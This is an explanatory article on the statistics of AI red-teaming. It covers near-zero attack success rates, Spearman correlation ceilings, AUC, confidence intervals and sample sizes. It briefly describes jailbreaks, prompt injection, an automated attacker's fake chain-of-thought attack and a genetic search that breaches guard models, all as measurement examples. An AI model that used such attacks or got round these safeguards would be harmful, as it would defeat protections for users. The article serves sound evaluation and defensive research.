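# Statistical Power and Spearman Correlation When Attack Success Rates Are Near Zero

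## Attack success rates, rank correlation and how studies combine them

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. Most of the attacks are text. In a jailbreak, the attacker rewords or wraps a harmful request so that a language model complies with it. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent (a model that uses tools on a user's behalf) will read. Researchers run hundreds or thousands of these attacks, count the successes, and then often look for factors associated with success, such as the length of the prompt or the capability of the model. They commonly use Spearman's rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two orderings agree. It is easy to compute and does not require the data to follow a bell curve or a straight line. However, it behaves oddly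 when almost every attack fails, which is now the case for the best-defended models.

### Attempts, successes and rates

An attempt is one run of one attack against one system. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, reads the response and decides whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Research groups give their judges different criteria for success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so four successes in 400 attempts give an ASR of 1%.

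That 1% is an estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as a measurement of an underlying attack success probability. This probability depends on the criteria for success, the mix of harmful requests the researchers have in mind, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries they get. Changing any of these changes the probability, even for the same model. If they all stay fixed and the researchers draw 400 fresh prompts, the number of successes may still be two or seven, although the underlying probability is the same.

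Developers often report other figures alongside the success rate per attempt, and these are usually much higher. One is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a fixed number of tries, often 15. Another is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the gap arises because an automated attacker tries many unproductive paths while it searches. The rate per attempt therefore measures how often an attack succeeds, while the scenario figure measures whether a determined attacker can find any way in. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 instead gave a robustness score in which higher is better, as VentureBeat noted. Readers therefore need to check what each published number measures before comparing them.

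### Why rates per attempt are now so low

The figures come mostly from system cards and technical reports, where developers publish test results for new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes tests of prompt injection. For coding tasks, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. On a separate benchmark of indirect injections, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

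Reflection, a developer of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), published its report in November 2026. Reflection ran eleven models through two injection tests, MirrorDojo with 949 attacked episodes per model and MirrorDyn with 560. Three of the models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.0% on at least one test, and two others had ASRs above 30% on both.

The table below lists some of these rates with the implied number of successes (rate multiplied by attempts). Anthropic tested the Claude models, shown here with extended thinking on, and Reflection tested the rest.

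| System under attack | Test | Attempts | ASR per attempt | Successes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use | 1,290 | 31.5% | 406 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use | 1,290 | 3.70% | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 8,000 | 0.56% | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 with injection probes | Coding | 8,000 | 0.18% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | 2,800 | 0.54% | 15 |
| Inkling 1T | MirrorDojo | 949 | 43.4% | 412 |
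| Beam | MirrorDojo | 949 | 3.1% | 29 |
| Beam with a defensive policy | MirrorDojo | 949 | 0.3% | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | MirrorDyn | 560 | 0.2% | 1 |

The last column matters most for what follows, because thousands of attempts can produce only a dozen successes, or just one. In Anthropic's computer-use test with thinking off, the ASR rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic added a safeguard. The rise came from one extra success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic rightly called it "not distinguishable from noise".

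Part of the fall in these rates comes from training. OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and trained it against a set of defending models. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned it for resisting while still finishing their tasks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI has used the resulting attacks to train its released models since GPT-5.3. One attack that GPT-Red found, a fake chain of thought, succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but succeeds against the later GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injection attempts.

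Developers also add defenses around the model. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and in the coding test they cut the ASR of Claude Opus 5 by about two thirds. Reflection added a short policy to its agent's instructions, telling it to treat tool outputs as data and never as orders, and Beam's ASR on MirrorDojo fell from 3.1% to 0.3%.

Some of the low rates depend as much on the attack as on the model. Reflection planted the same fixed message for every model, and it cautions that 0% means no successes were observed in those episodes, not that the failure rate is zero. OpenAI's 0.05% comes from an attacker whose earlier attacks had been used to train OpenAI's models. On the indirect-injection benchmark in Anthropic's card, a single attempt against the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 3.1% of the time, about sixty times as often. The two figures can both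 be correct because they come from different kinds of attack and so estimate different probabilities, which is the point Chouldechova and colleagues make.

Outside testers also find low rates, but they use different units. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's public tracker put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3% within 15 attacks, so the rate for a single attack can hardly be higher than that. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models in the summer of 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it found no universal jailbreaks for two of the models, and 448 and 249 for the other two.

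Success rates near zero are therefore common among the best-defended models but far from universal. Cisco tested 15 proprietary models from five large vendors. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives single-turn success rates from 2.19% to 64.91%. When the attacker could adapt over a conversation, the rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.7% in single-turn attacks to 24.7% in multi-turn attacks. A researcher who is free to choose the attack can sometimes choose one that succeeds often, but one studying single attempts on a hardened model has to work with few successes.

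### Rank correlation on six attempts

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Tied values each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied, called the midrank. Ties cause little trouble for a continuous quantity such as prompt length, but when the data record only success or failure, nearly all the values are tied, because every failure ties with every other failure.

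Suppose a researcher makes six attempts with prompts of different lengths and one succeeds. Prompt length is the predictor, the variable whose association with success the researcher wants to measure.

| Attempt | Prompt length (words) | Rank of length | Outcome | Midrank of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | Failure | 3 |
| B | 55 | 2 | Failure | 3 |
| C | 80 | 3 | Failure | 3 |
| D | 120 | 4 | Failure | 3 |
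| E | 150 | 5 | Success | 6 |
| F | 300 | 6 | Failure | 3 |

The five failures would have filled ranks 1 to 5, so each gets the average, 3. The success gets rank 6. Writing x for the rank of length and y for the midrank of the outcome, the coefficient is

ρ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the means, both 3.5 here. Attempt E contributes 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 to the top of the fraction and the five failures together contribute 0.75, which makes 4.5. Below the line stand 17.5 for the lengths and 7.5 for the outcomes, and the square root of their product is about 11.46. The correlation is 4.5 / 11.46, or 0.39.

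Spearman correlation uses only the order of the prompt lengths, so it would still be 0.39 if prompt F had 3,000 words instead of 300. This insensitivity to extreme values is one reason researchers like the method. But with only one success, the correlation depends entirely on where that success falls in the order. If attempt B had succeeded instead of E, the correlation would have been −0.39.

Studies use a few standard measures of how far to trust a coefficient calculated from a sample. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the predictor and success were unrelated. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in a set share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For four successes in 400 independent attempts,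 the 95% interval for the ASR runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, which is wide for a rate of 1%. Power is the probability that a study detects an association of a given size if that association exists. A study with 20% power would miss such an association four times out of five.

### One row per attempt, or one row per model

Studies correlate attack success with a predictor at two levels. An attempt-level analysis has one row for each attempt, with the predictor in one column and success or failure in the other, as in the toy table. It can test, for example, whether longer prompts succeed more often against a given system.

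A group-level analysis pools attempts by model, attack or prompt, computes an ASR for each group, and correlates those rates with some property of the groups. It can be used to examine, for example, whether more capable models have lower ASRs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across 13 models whose ASRs ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

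The sample size depends on the level of analysis. Reflection's MirrorDojo results without the defensive policy come from more than 10,000 episodes, but a correlation between the eleven models' attack success rates and, say, their sizes would have only eleven data points. The extra episodes make each rate more precise but do not add models. A finding at one level also does not answer questions at the other. For example, a finding that larger models have lower rates would not show which prompts succeed against any particular model.

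### Four successes in 400 attempts

In a hypothetical study, a red team writes 400 prompts, no two of the same length, and runs each once against one system. A judge records four successes and 396 failures, an ASR of 1%, which is higher than several of the rates in the system cards. The team wants to know whether prompt length is related to success, so it ranks the prompts from 1 (the shortest) to 400 (the longest). The successful prompts have ranks 226, 352, 380 and 395.

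All four successful prompts are in the longer half, and three are among the 50 longest. Their average length rank is 338, against 199 for the failed prompts. In the ranking of outcomes, the 396 failures share the midrank 198.5 and the four successes share 398.5. The same formula as before gives a Spearman correlation of 0.12, with a p-value of about 0.017.

A reader might interpret the coefficient of 0.12 and the p-value of 0.017 as if they came from a study with 200 successes and 200 failures. Because the p-value is well under 0.05, this reader would conclude that longer prompts succeed more often against this system, and because the coefficient is close to zero, that length matters only a little. Based on this interpretation, a red team might start writing longer prompts, and a defender might decide that a filter on length is not worth the trouble.

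## Why Spearman's coefficient shrinks when successes are rare

Spearman's coefficient depends on both how well the predictor orders the attempts and how common success is. With four successes in 400 attempts, a correlation of 0.12 between prompt length and success means that a successful prompt was longer than a failed one in 85% of comparisons. If half of the attempts had succeeded, the same coefficient would mean that prompt length hardly distinguished successes from failures. A short derivation separates the two effects.

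### From ranks to a formula

AUC ("area under the curve") measures only how successes and failures are ordered by the predictor. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher predictor value, with ties counting as half. This share, written A, is 0.5 when there is no association and 1 when every success ranks above every failure. The running example has 4 × 396 = 1,584 such pairs. The successful prompt is longer in 1,343 of them, so A is 0.85.

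To connect A with Spearman's coefficient, suppose that no two attempts have the same predictor value. Let n1 be the number of successes, n0 the number of failures, n their total and p = n1/n.

A correlation does not change when we shift or stretch one of the variables. The outcome has only two midranks (198.5 and 398.5 in the example), so we can replace them with 0 and 1. The covariance between the ranks and a 0/1 variable is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average rank of the successes and that of the failures. The standard deviation of the 0/1 variable is √(p(1 − p)), and that of the ranks 1 to n is very nearly n/√12. Dividing the covariance by both gives

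ρ ≈ gap × √(p(1 − p)) × √12 / n

The gap depends only on A and n. A success's rank is 1 plus the number of attempts below it. On average, A × n0 failures and (n1 − 1)/2 other successes lie below a success, so the average rank of the successes is A·n0 + (n1 + 1)/2. By the same argument, the average rank of the failures is (1 − A)·n1 + (n0 + 1)/2. Subtracting one from the other leaves n(2A − 1)/2. Putting this into the formula cancels n, and √12/2 is √3, so

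ρ ≈ √(3p(1 − p)) × (2A − 1)

In the running example, the square root is 0.172 and 2A − 1 is 0.696. Their product is 0.12, the value the team calculated. The exact formula has an extra factor of n/√(n² − 1), which makes no visible difference at 400 attempts and adds 1.4% at six.

Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025) derive the same relation another way in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*. They divide the covariance of the ranks by the variance of the outcome's ranks alone, and prove that for a binary outcome the result is exactly 2A − 1. The denominator of Spearman's coefficient also includes the spread of the predictor's ranks. When almost every attempt fails, the outcome's midranks are nearly all equal while the predictor's ranks run from 1 to n, and this mismatch shrinks the coefficient.

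### The ceiling at different success rates

A perfect predictor has A = 1, so the largest Spearman correlation it can reach is √(3p(1 − p)). The table shows this maximum, the correlation of a predictor with an AUC of 0.85, and the AUC implied by a correlation of 0.12.

| Attack success rate | Ceiling | Correlation if AUC is 0.85 | AUC if correlation is 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
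| 10% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.04 | Impossible |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for. At a success rate of 1%, the squared ceiling is about 0.03. So even if the four successful prompts had been the four longest, knowing which attempts succeeded would account for only about 3% of the variation in length ranks, because it would not help order the 396 failures by length.

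Verbal labels for correlations ignore all this. The cut-offs vary between textbooks, but a value below 0.2 usually counts as "very weak" or "negligible". At a 1% success rate a perfect predictor gets that label too. The reader who took 0.12 to mean that length matters only a little was off by a wide margin about the strength of the association in these data, since 0.12 is about 70% of the highest value available. (Whether four successes are enough to trust the association is a separate problem.)

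The ceiling also distorts comparisons between models. In Anthropic's browser-use tests, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Claude Opus 5. If a feature of the attacks had an AUC of 0.85 against both models, its Spearman correlation with success would be 0.56 for Opus 4.8 and 0.23 for Opus 5. A researcher comparing the two coefficients might conclude that Opus 5 is less sensitive to the feature, even though the feature separates successes from failures equally well for both models.

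Walz and colleagues show that no coefficient can treat both variables alike and also give a score of 1 to every perfect predictor and to no other. Prompt length could predict success perfectly if all prompts above some length succeeded and all others failed, but success could not predict length perfectly, because hundreds of different lengths share the outcome "failure". A symmetric coefficient gives both directions the same score, so it must either give the perfect predictor less than 1 or give the imperfect one a 1 as well.

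### Versions that handle ties differently

Some papers calculate Spearman's rho without correcting for ties. They rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1 and multiply their covariance by 12, which is the right constant when no values are tied. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2026) calls this version "Spearman's rho" and the midrank version "grade correlation". Common software, including R and the Python library SciPy, calculates the midrank version under the name Spearman.

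Without the correction, the ceiling for a binary outcome is 3p(1 − p), the square of the ceiling in the table. It is 0.75 at a 50% success rate, 0.27 at 10% and 0.03 at 1%. In the running example, the coefficient is 0.021 instead of 0.12. Both values come from the same data with the same AUC, so a reader who does not know which version a paper used could misjudge the correlation by a factor of six.

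Without a correction for ties, Spearman's coefficient is below 1 even when a binary variable is compared with itself. Safari-Katesari, Samadi and Zaroudi (2020), in *Modeling Count Data via Copulas*, derive a formula for two binary variables that reduces to three times their covariance. For two identical variables with success rate p, it gives 3p(1 − p), which is about 0.03 when p is 1%. Mukhopadhyay and Parzen (2014), in *LP Approach to Statistical Modeling*, use the same case to argue for a tie-adjusted version, which gives 1.

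A worse error comes from the shortcut formula in many introductory textbooks, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an attempt's two ranks. The formula is valid only without ties. With midranks, it gives 0.51 for the running example, but it would give 0.49 even if length and success were unrelated. Someone who used this formula, by hand or in a script, would report a substantial correlation for any predictor.

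### When the predictor is also yes or no

Many features of an attack are either present or absent: the prompt uses role-play or it does not. The correlation between two binary variables is called phi (φ), and Spearman's midrank coefficient reduces to it. If q is the share of attempts with the feature, and r is the share that both have the feature and succeed, then

φ = (r − pq) / √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q))

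Phi can reach 1 only if the two rates are equal. When success is rarer than the feature, phi is largest if every success has the feature, and its maximum is √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))). If half of the 400 prompts used role-play and all four successes (1% of prompts) came from that half, phi would be 0.10.

The maximum phi rises quickly as the feature rate and the success rate get closer. If only eight prompts had used some unusual encoding, and all four successes had been among them, phi would be 0.70. Part of the difference from the role-play phi is real, since half of the encoded prompts would have succeeded, compared with 2% of the role-play prompts. But a researcher who ranks features by phi should expect rare features near the top, because common features cannot have a high phi when successes are rare.

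Phi is undefined when either variable is constant. If no attack succeeds, or if every prompt uses role-play, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Software then returns a missing value, which researchers should not replace with zero because the data contain no information about the association.

### Overlapping failures in layered defenses

Developers stack safeguards in the hope that the correlation between their failures, which phi measures, is low. Suppose two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If phi between their failures is 0.5, then 5.5% get past both.

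Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure it. They put seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a guard model (a separate model that screens prompts and responses), two probes that read the target's internal activations, and an aggregator that runs several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and takes the majority result. A genetic search, which recombines and mutates prompts over 30 generations, attacked each safeguard with 100 harmful requests, and an automated grader judged which requests got through. They ran the whole search three times with different random seeds, then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily.

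Because the search is random, two runs against the same safeguard do not breach it on exactly the same requests. The phi coefficient between repeated runs measures test-retest reliability and indicates how much agreement one could hope to find between two different safeguards.

| Target and safeguard | Breach rate | Phi between repeated runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 74% | 0.66, 0.64, 0.56 | 0.62 |
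| Vicuna, token-anomaly filter | 74% | 0.64, 0.69, 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Vicuna, aggregator | 65% | 0.46, 0.36, 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Vicuna, guard model | 3% | 0.66, 0.66, 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2, none | 15% | 0.50, 0.24, 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Llama-2, guard model | 1.3% | −0.01, −0.01, 0.70 | 0.23 |

On Vicuna, the pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had phi values from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair that overlapped measurably more than two runs against no safeguard at all, which had a phi of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so runs overlap even without a safeguard.

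The pairs with the guard model had phi values from 0.01 to 0.11, but for at least one pair the low value does not mean that the two defenses fail on different requests. The study reports a phi of 0.11 for the guard model and the likelihood filter (a filter for improbable text), which have breach rates of 3% and 72%. With those rates, phi cannot exceed about 0.11, so almost every request that got past the guard must also have got past the filter. The study warns that phi is not comparable between pairs with different breach rates unless it is normalized.

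At low breach rates, the reliabilities depend on single requests. The guard model's values on Vicuna match three breaches per run out of 100 requests: phi is 0.66 for two runs that share two breached requests and 0.31 for two runs that share one. The values on Llama-2 match runs with one, one and two breaches. One pair of runs shares a breached request, which gives 0.70, and the other two pairs share none, which gives values just below zero. The average of these three values, 0.23, is therefore almost meaningless as a measure of reliability.

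Even the undefended Llama-2, with about 15 breaches per run, was too unstable for the comparison. After two runs the baseline was 0.50 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which would have confirmed the result from Vicuna. After the third run the baseline fell to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded it. The authors conclude that this kind of analysis works only where defenses are weak. Both targets are small, older models, but the problem of having few successes applies at least as much to today's best-defended systems, where success rates are even lower.

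### Scores that are mostly zero

Some judges grade responses on a scale, for example from 0 (refusal) to 1 (fully harmful answer). This finer scale barely raises the ceiling when most scores are zero, because the ceiling depends almost entirely on the share of tied zeros. If 99% of the scores are exactly zero and the rest are all different, the ceiling for an untied predictor is √(1 − 0.99³), which is 0.17 to two decimals, as before.

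*Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) derives the limits of Spearman's coefficient, without tie correction, when both variables are mostly zero. Let z1 and z2 be the shares of zeros. If ties among nonzero values are negligible, the largest attainable value is 1 − z³, where z is the larger of the two shares. If the shares add up to at least 1, the smallest attainable value is −3(1 − z1)(1 − z2). The negative limit can be much closer to zero than the positive one. Two mostly-zero variables can rise together on the same few cases, but one has little room to fall as the other rises, since both are already zero in nearly all cases.

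Arends and colleagues give an example from insurance. Among 40,284 policyholders in Spain, followed from 2010 to 2014, 94% made no motor claim and 91% made no home claim. The Spearman correlation between the numbers of motor and home claims was 0.0031, and the attainable range was −0.016 to 0.17. The estimate was only about 2% of the largest possible value, so they rightly still call the association small. In one of their simulations, with 80% extra zeros in both variables and strong dependence, the average estimate was 0.35, close to the upper limit of 0.40. The attainable limits are therefore worth computing before judging a coefficient, but a tiny coefficient can still reflect a weak association.

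### Coefficients that do not shrink

Several alternatives compare pairs of attempts and differ in how they count ties. AUC uses only pairs with one success and one failure, so the many failures tied with each other do not dilute it. For a binary outcome, Somers' D equals 2 × AUC − 1, which puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1, and is also called the rank-biserial correlation. A pair tied on the predictor counts as half a win in AUC and contributes nothing to D. Both measures require the researcher to specify which variable is the outcome.

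Kendall's tau-b starts from the number of pairs that the two variables order the same way minus the number they order oppositely. It then adjusts for ties in each variable separately and, like Spearman's coefficient, treats the two variables symmetrically. Its maximum for an untied predictor is √(2p(1 − p)), or 0.14 at a success rate of 1%, so switching from Spearman to tau-b does not fix the shrinkage. Goodman-Kruskal gamma drops every pair that is tied on either variable. With an untied predictor, it equals Somers' D.

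The next table applies them to prompt length in the running example and to the imagined role-play feature, which is present in 200 of the 400 prompts, including all four successes. The standard error is roughly how far chance alone would typically move the coefficient from its no-association value. It comes from the large-sample formulas of Pohle and colleagues, so it is only approximate with four successes.

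| Coefficient | Ceiling at 1%, untied predictor | Prompt length | Standard error for length | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman, no tie correction | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Spearman, midranks | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Somers' D | 1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Goodman-Kruskal gamma | 1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

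Gamma is 1 for role-play even though 196 of the 200 role-play prompts failed, because it leaves out those failures, which tie with the successes on the predictor. Pohle and colleagues favor gamma as the simplest coefficient that reaches 1 under the strongest possible dependence given the two variables' distributions. Role-play meets that standard because no feature shared by half the prompts could do better. The stricter standard of Walz and colleagues is more useful for predicting which attacks succeed. Somers' D and AUC reach 1 only if the predictor fully determines the outcome, so the ties lower both for role-play.

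AUC also has a drawback, because it does not reflect the success rate. Even with an AUC of 0.85, a filter can block mostly prompts that would have failed anyway. In the running example, a defender who blocked the longest tenth of the prompts would stop two of the four successful attacks, along with 38 prompts that would have failed. Studies that report an AUC should also report the number of successes.

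None of these coefficients makes the data more informative. Dividing the Spearman correlation by its ceiling raises it from 0.12 to 0.70, but also raises its standard error from 0.05 to 0.29. In every row of the table, the estimate for prompt length is the same 2.4 standard errors from no association. The estimate still depends on four prompts. If the shortest of them had ranked 26th in length instead of 226th, Somers' D would have been 0.44.

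## How many attempts and successes a study needs

Four successes are too few for most purposes. The number needed depends on whether a red team wants to bound a success rate, compare two rates, or find out what predicts success. The calculations below assume independent attempts. Repeated attempts on the same prompt or scenario provide less information than the same number of independent attempts.

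### Putting a limit on a rate

Suppose a team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success probability is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. At any higher rate, a run with no successes would be even less likely, so the upper 95% bound is about 1%. For n attempts without a success, the rule of three puts this bound at about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

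By this rule, the 0.0% results in Reflection's injection tests are compatible with true rates of up to about 0.3% (949 episodes) or 0.5% (560 episodes). Supporting a claim that a rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts with no successes. Even if the true rate were 0.05%, 3,000 attempts would produce no successes only 22% of the time, so a team that wants to make this claim should usually plan for more attempts and expect a few successes.

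Academic studies are often much smaller. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that common jailbreak datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some papers use as few as 40. If a researcher runs each prompt once and sees no success, the upper bound on the success rate is 3% with 100 prompts and 7% with 40.

The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, but software usually returns a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side and raises the upper limit for zero successes to about 3.7/n. The Clopper-Pearson method calculates such limits exactly. For four successes in 400 attempts, the lower limit is 0.27%, the success rate at which four or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 2.54%, the rate at which four or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

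The Wilson interval is an approximation. It contains every rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is calculated from p. For four successes in 400 attempts, the interval runs from 0.39% to 2.54%.

The formula in most textbooks instead calculates the standard error from the observed rate, then goes 1.96 standard errors above and below that rate. For the same data, this normal-theory interval runs from 0.02% to 1.98%, and both limits are too low. With three or fewer successes, the lower limit is negative. With no successes, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that attacks never succeed.

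Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 datasets for each probability at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. At 100 observations, the normal-theory 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals that start from a uniform prior did well.

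Most of the simulated rates were far from zero, however, and near zero the textbook formula does much worse. For 400 attempts, the binomial distribution gives these chances that a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate:

| True success rate | Normal-theory | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 94% | 99% |

The 33% arises because two thirds of studies at that rate would record no successes and report an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. The extra width seems acceptable for a safety claim, where understating the rate is the more serious error.

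*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) reports Wilson intervals for its English question-answering tests. One judge marked 0.15% of a model's answers as unfaithful to the source text, with an interval of 0.09% to 0.24%, which matches 18 cases in 12,000. The 12,000 answers came from only 500 passages, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

At low rates, the relative precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of successes, n1. One standard error is about 1/√n1 of the rate, so estimating a rate to within ±20% (two standard errors) takes roughly 100 successes. That requires about 10,000 attempts at a rate of 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

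### Comparing two rates

A team that has added a safeguard may want to know whether it cut the success rate from 1% to 0.5%. If each arm of the comparison has n attempts, the observed difference has a standard error of √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/n), where p1 and p2 are the two true rates. A difference is significant at the 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to clear that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

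n = 2.80² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the bracketed term is 0.0099 + 0.0050 = 0.0149 and the squared difference is 0.000025. Multiplying their ratio by 2.80², or about 7.85, gives about 4,700 attempts per arm, or 9,400 in all. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, is more conservative and requires about 5,100 per arm.

Those 4,700 attempts would produce about 47 successes without the safeguard and 23 with it. Detecting any halving of a low rate takes nearly the same number of successes, so distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 attempts per arm. Larger differences take fewer successes to detect. A cut to one third takes only about 24 without the safeguard and eight with it.

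If the two rates in Anthropic's computer-use test (11 and 12 successes in 2,800 attempts) were the true ones, a study would need about 500,000 attempts per arm to tell them apart.

Running the same prompts against both systems can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the difference then depends only on prompts that succeed against one system and fail against the other. In the best case, every prompt that gets past the safeguard also succeeds without it, and comparing 1% with 0.5% would take about 1,600 prompts instead of 4,700. If a prompt's success against one system is unrelated to its success against the other, using the same prompts barely reduces the number needed.

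### Detecting an association

In 1987 Gottfried Noether published a simple sample-size formula for comparing the ranks of two groups, which here are the successes and the failures. For a binary outcome, Spearman's coefficient and AUC carry the same information, so the formula also covers a test of the Spearman correlation.

If the predictor and success are unrelated, the estimated AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(12np(1 − p)), where n is the number of attempts and p the success rate. As before, 80% power requires the true AUC, A, to be 2.80 standard errors from the value for no association:

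(A − 0.5)² = 7.85 / (12np(1 − p))

The product np is the number of successes, n1, and 12(A − 0.5)² equals 3(2A − 1)². Rearranging gives

n1(1 − p) = 2.62 / (2A − 1)²

When successes are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the required number of successes barely depends on the number of attempts. *A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Test for Latent Variables* gives a one-sided version of the formula that requires about a fifth fewer successes, for researchers who commit to one direction in advance.

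The table shows how many successes a study needs for 80% power at the 5% significance level when successes are rare, and how many attempts would produce that many on average. The column for a 50% success rate uses the full formula because the factor 1 − p matters at that rate.

| AUC | Successes when rare | Attempts at 50% | Attempts at 1% | Attempts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 66 | 262 | 6,600 | 66,000 |
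| 0.7 | 17 | 66 | 1,700 | 17,000 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 30 | 800 | 8,000 |

The hypothetical study with four successes does not meet the requirement in any row. By the formula, it reaches 80% power only for an AUC of about 0.91, and its power for an AUC of 0.7 is about 28%.

An ordinary power calculator can greatly underestimate the number of attempts a correlation study needs when successes are rare. Many users enter an expected correlation of 0.3, which textbooks call medium, and get an answer of about 85 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, 85 attempts would probably yield one success or none, and the correlation cannot exceed 0.17 anyway. The calculator gives a sensible answer only if the user first converts the AUC into a Spearman correlation at the expected success rate. At a rate of 1%, an AUC of 0.7 becomes a correlation of 0.07, which requires roughly 1,700 attempts.

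### Where the formula breaks down

*Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test* (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018) identifies two weaknesses in Noether's formula. The formula uses the standard error for no association even when there is an association, and it assumes that the predictor has no ties.

How much the first weakness matters depends on where the successes fall among the failures. Suppose prompt length follows a bell curve in both groups and the successful prompts are longer on average. With an AUC of 0.8, the successes cluster near the long end, the estimate varies less than Noether's formula assumes, and six or seven successes are enough, rather than the eight it gives. Now suppose 70% of the successful prompts are longer than every failed one, and the other 30% are shorter than every failed one. The AUC is then 0.7, and the estimate varies much more from study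 to study because it depends on how many successes of each kind turn up. Happ and colleagues' more general formula gives about 23 successes, compared with 17 from Noether's. Red-team data could well look like this if long role-play prompts and very short encoded prompts both work.

Ties push the requirement down. In one example from Happ and colleagues, pathologists score tissue damage in rats from 0 to 3, so most animals share a score. Noether's formula asks for 134 rats per group and theirs for 85. In their simulations, the larger study had 94% power instead of the intended 80%. For a yes-or-no feature present in half of the prompts, Noether's formula overstates the requirement by a third. (Comparing two equal arms is the same problem, with the arm as the predictor, which is why a halved success rate takes about 70 successes in total.)

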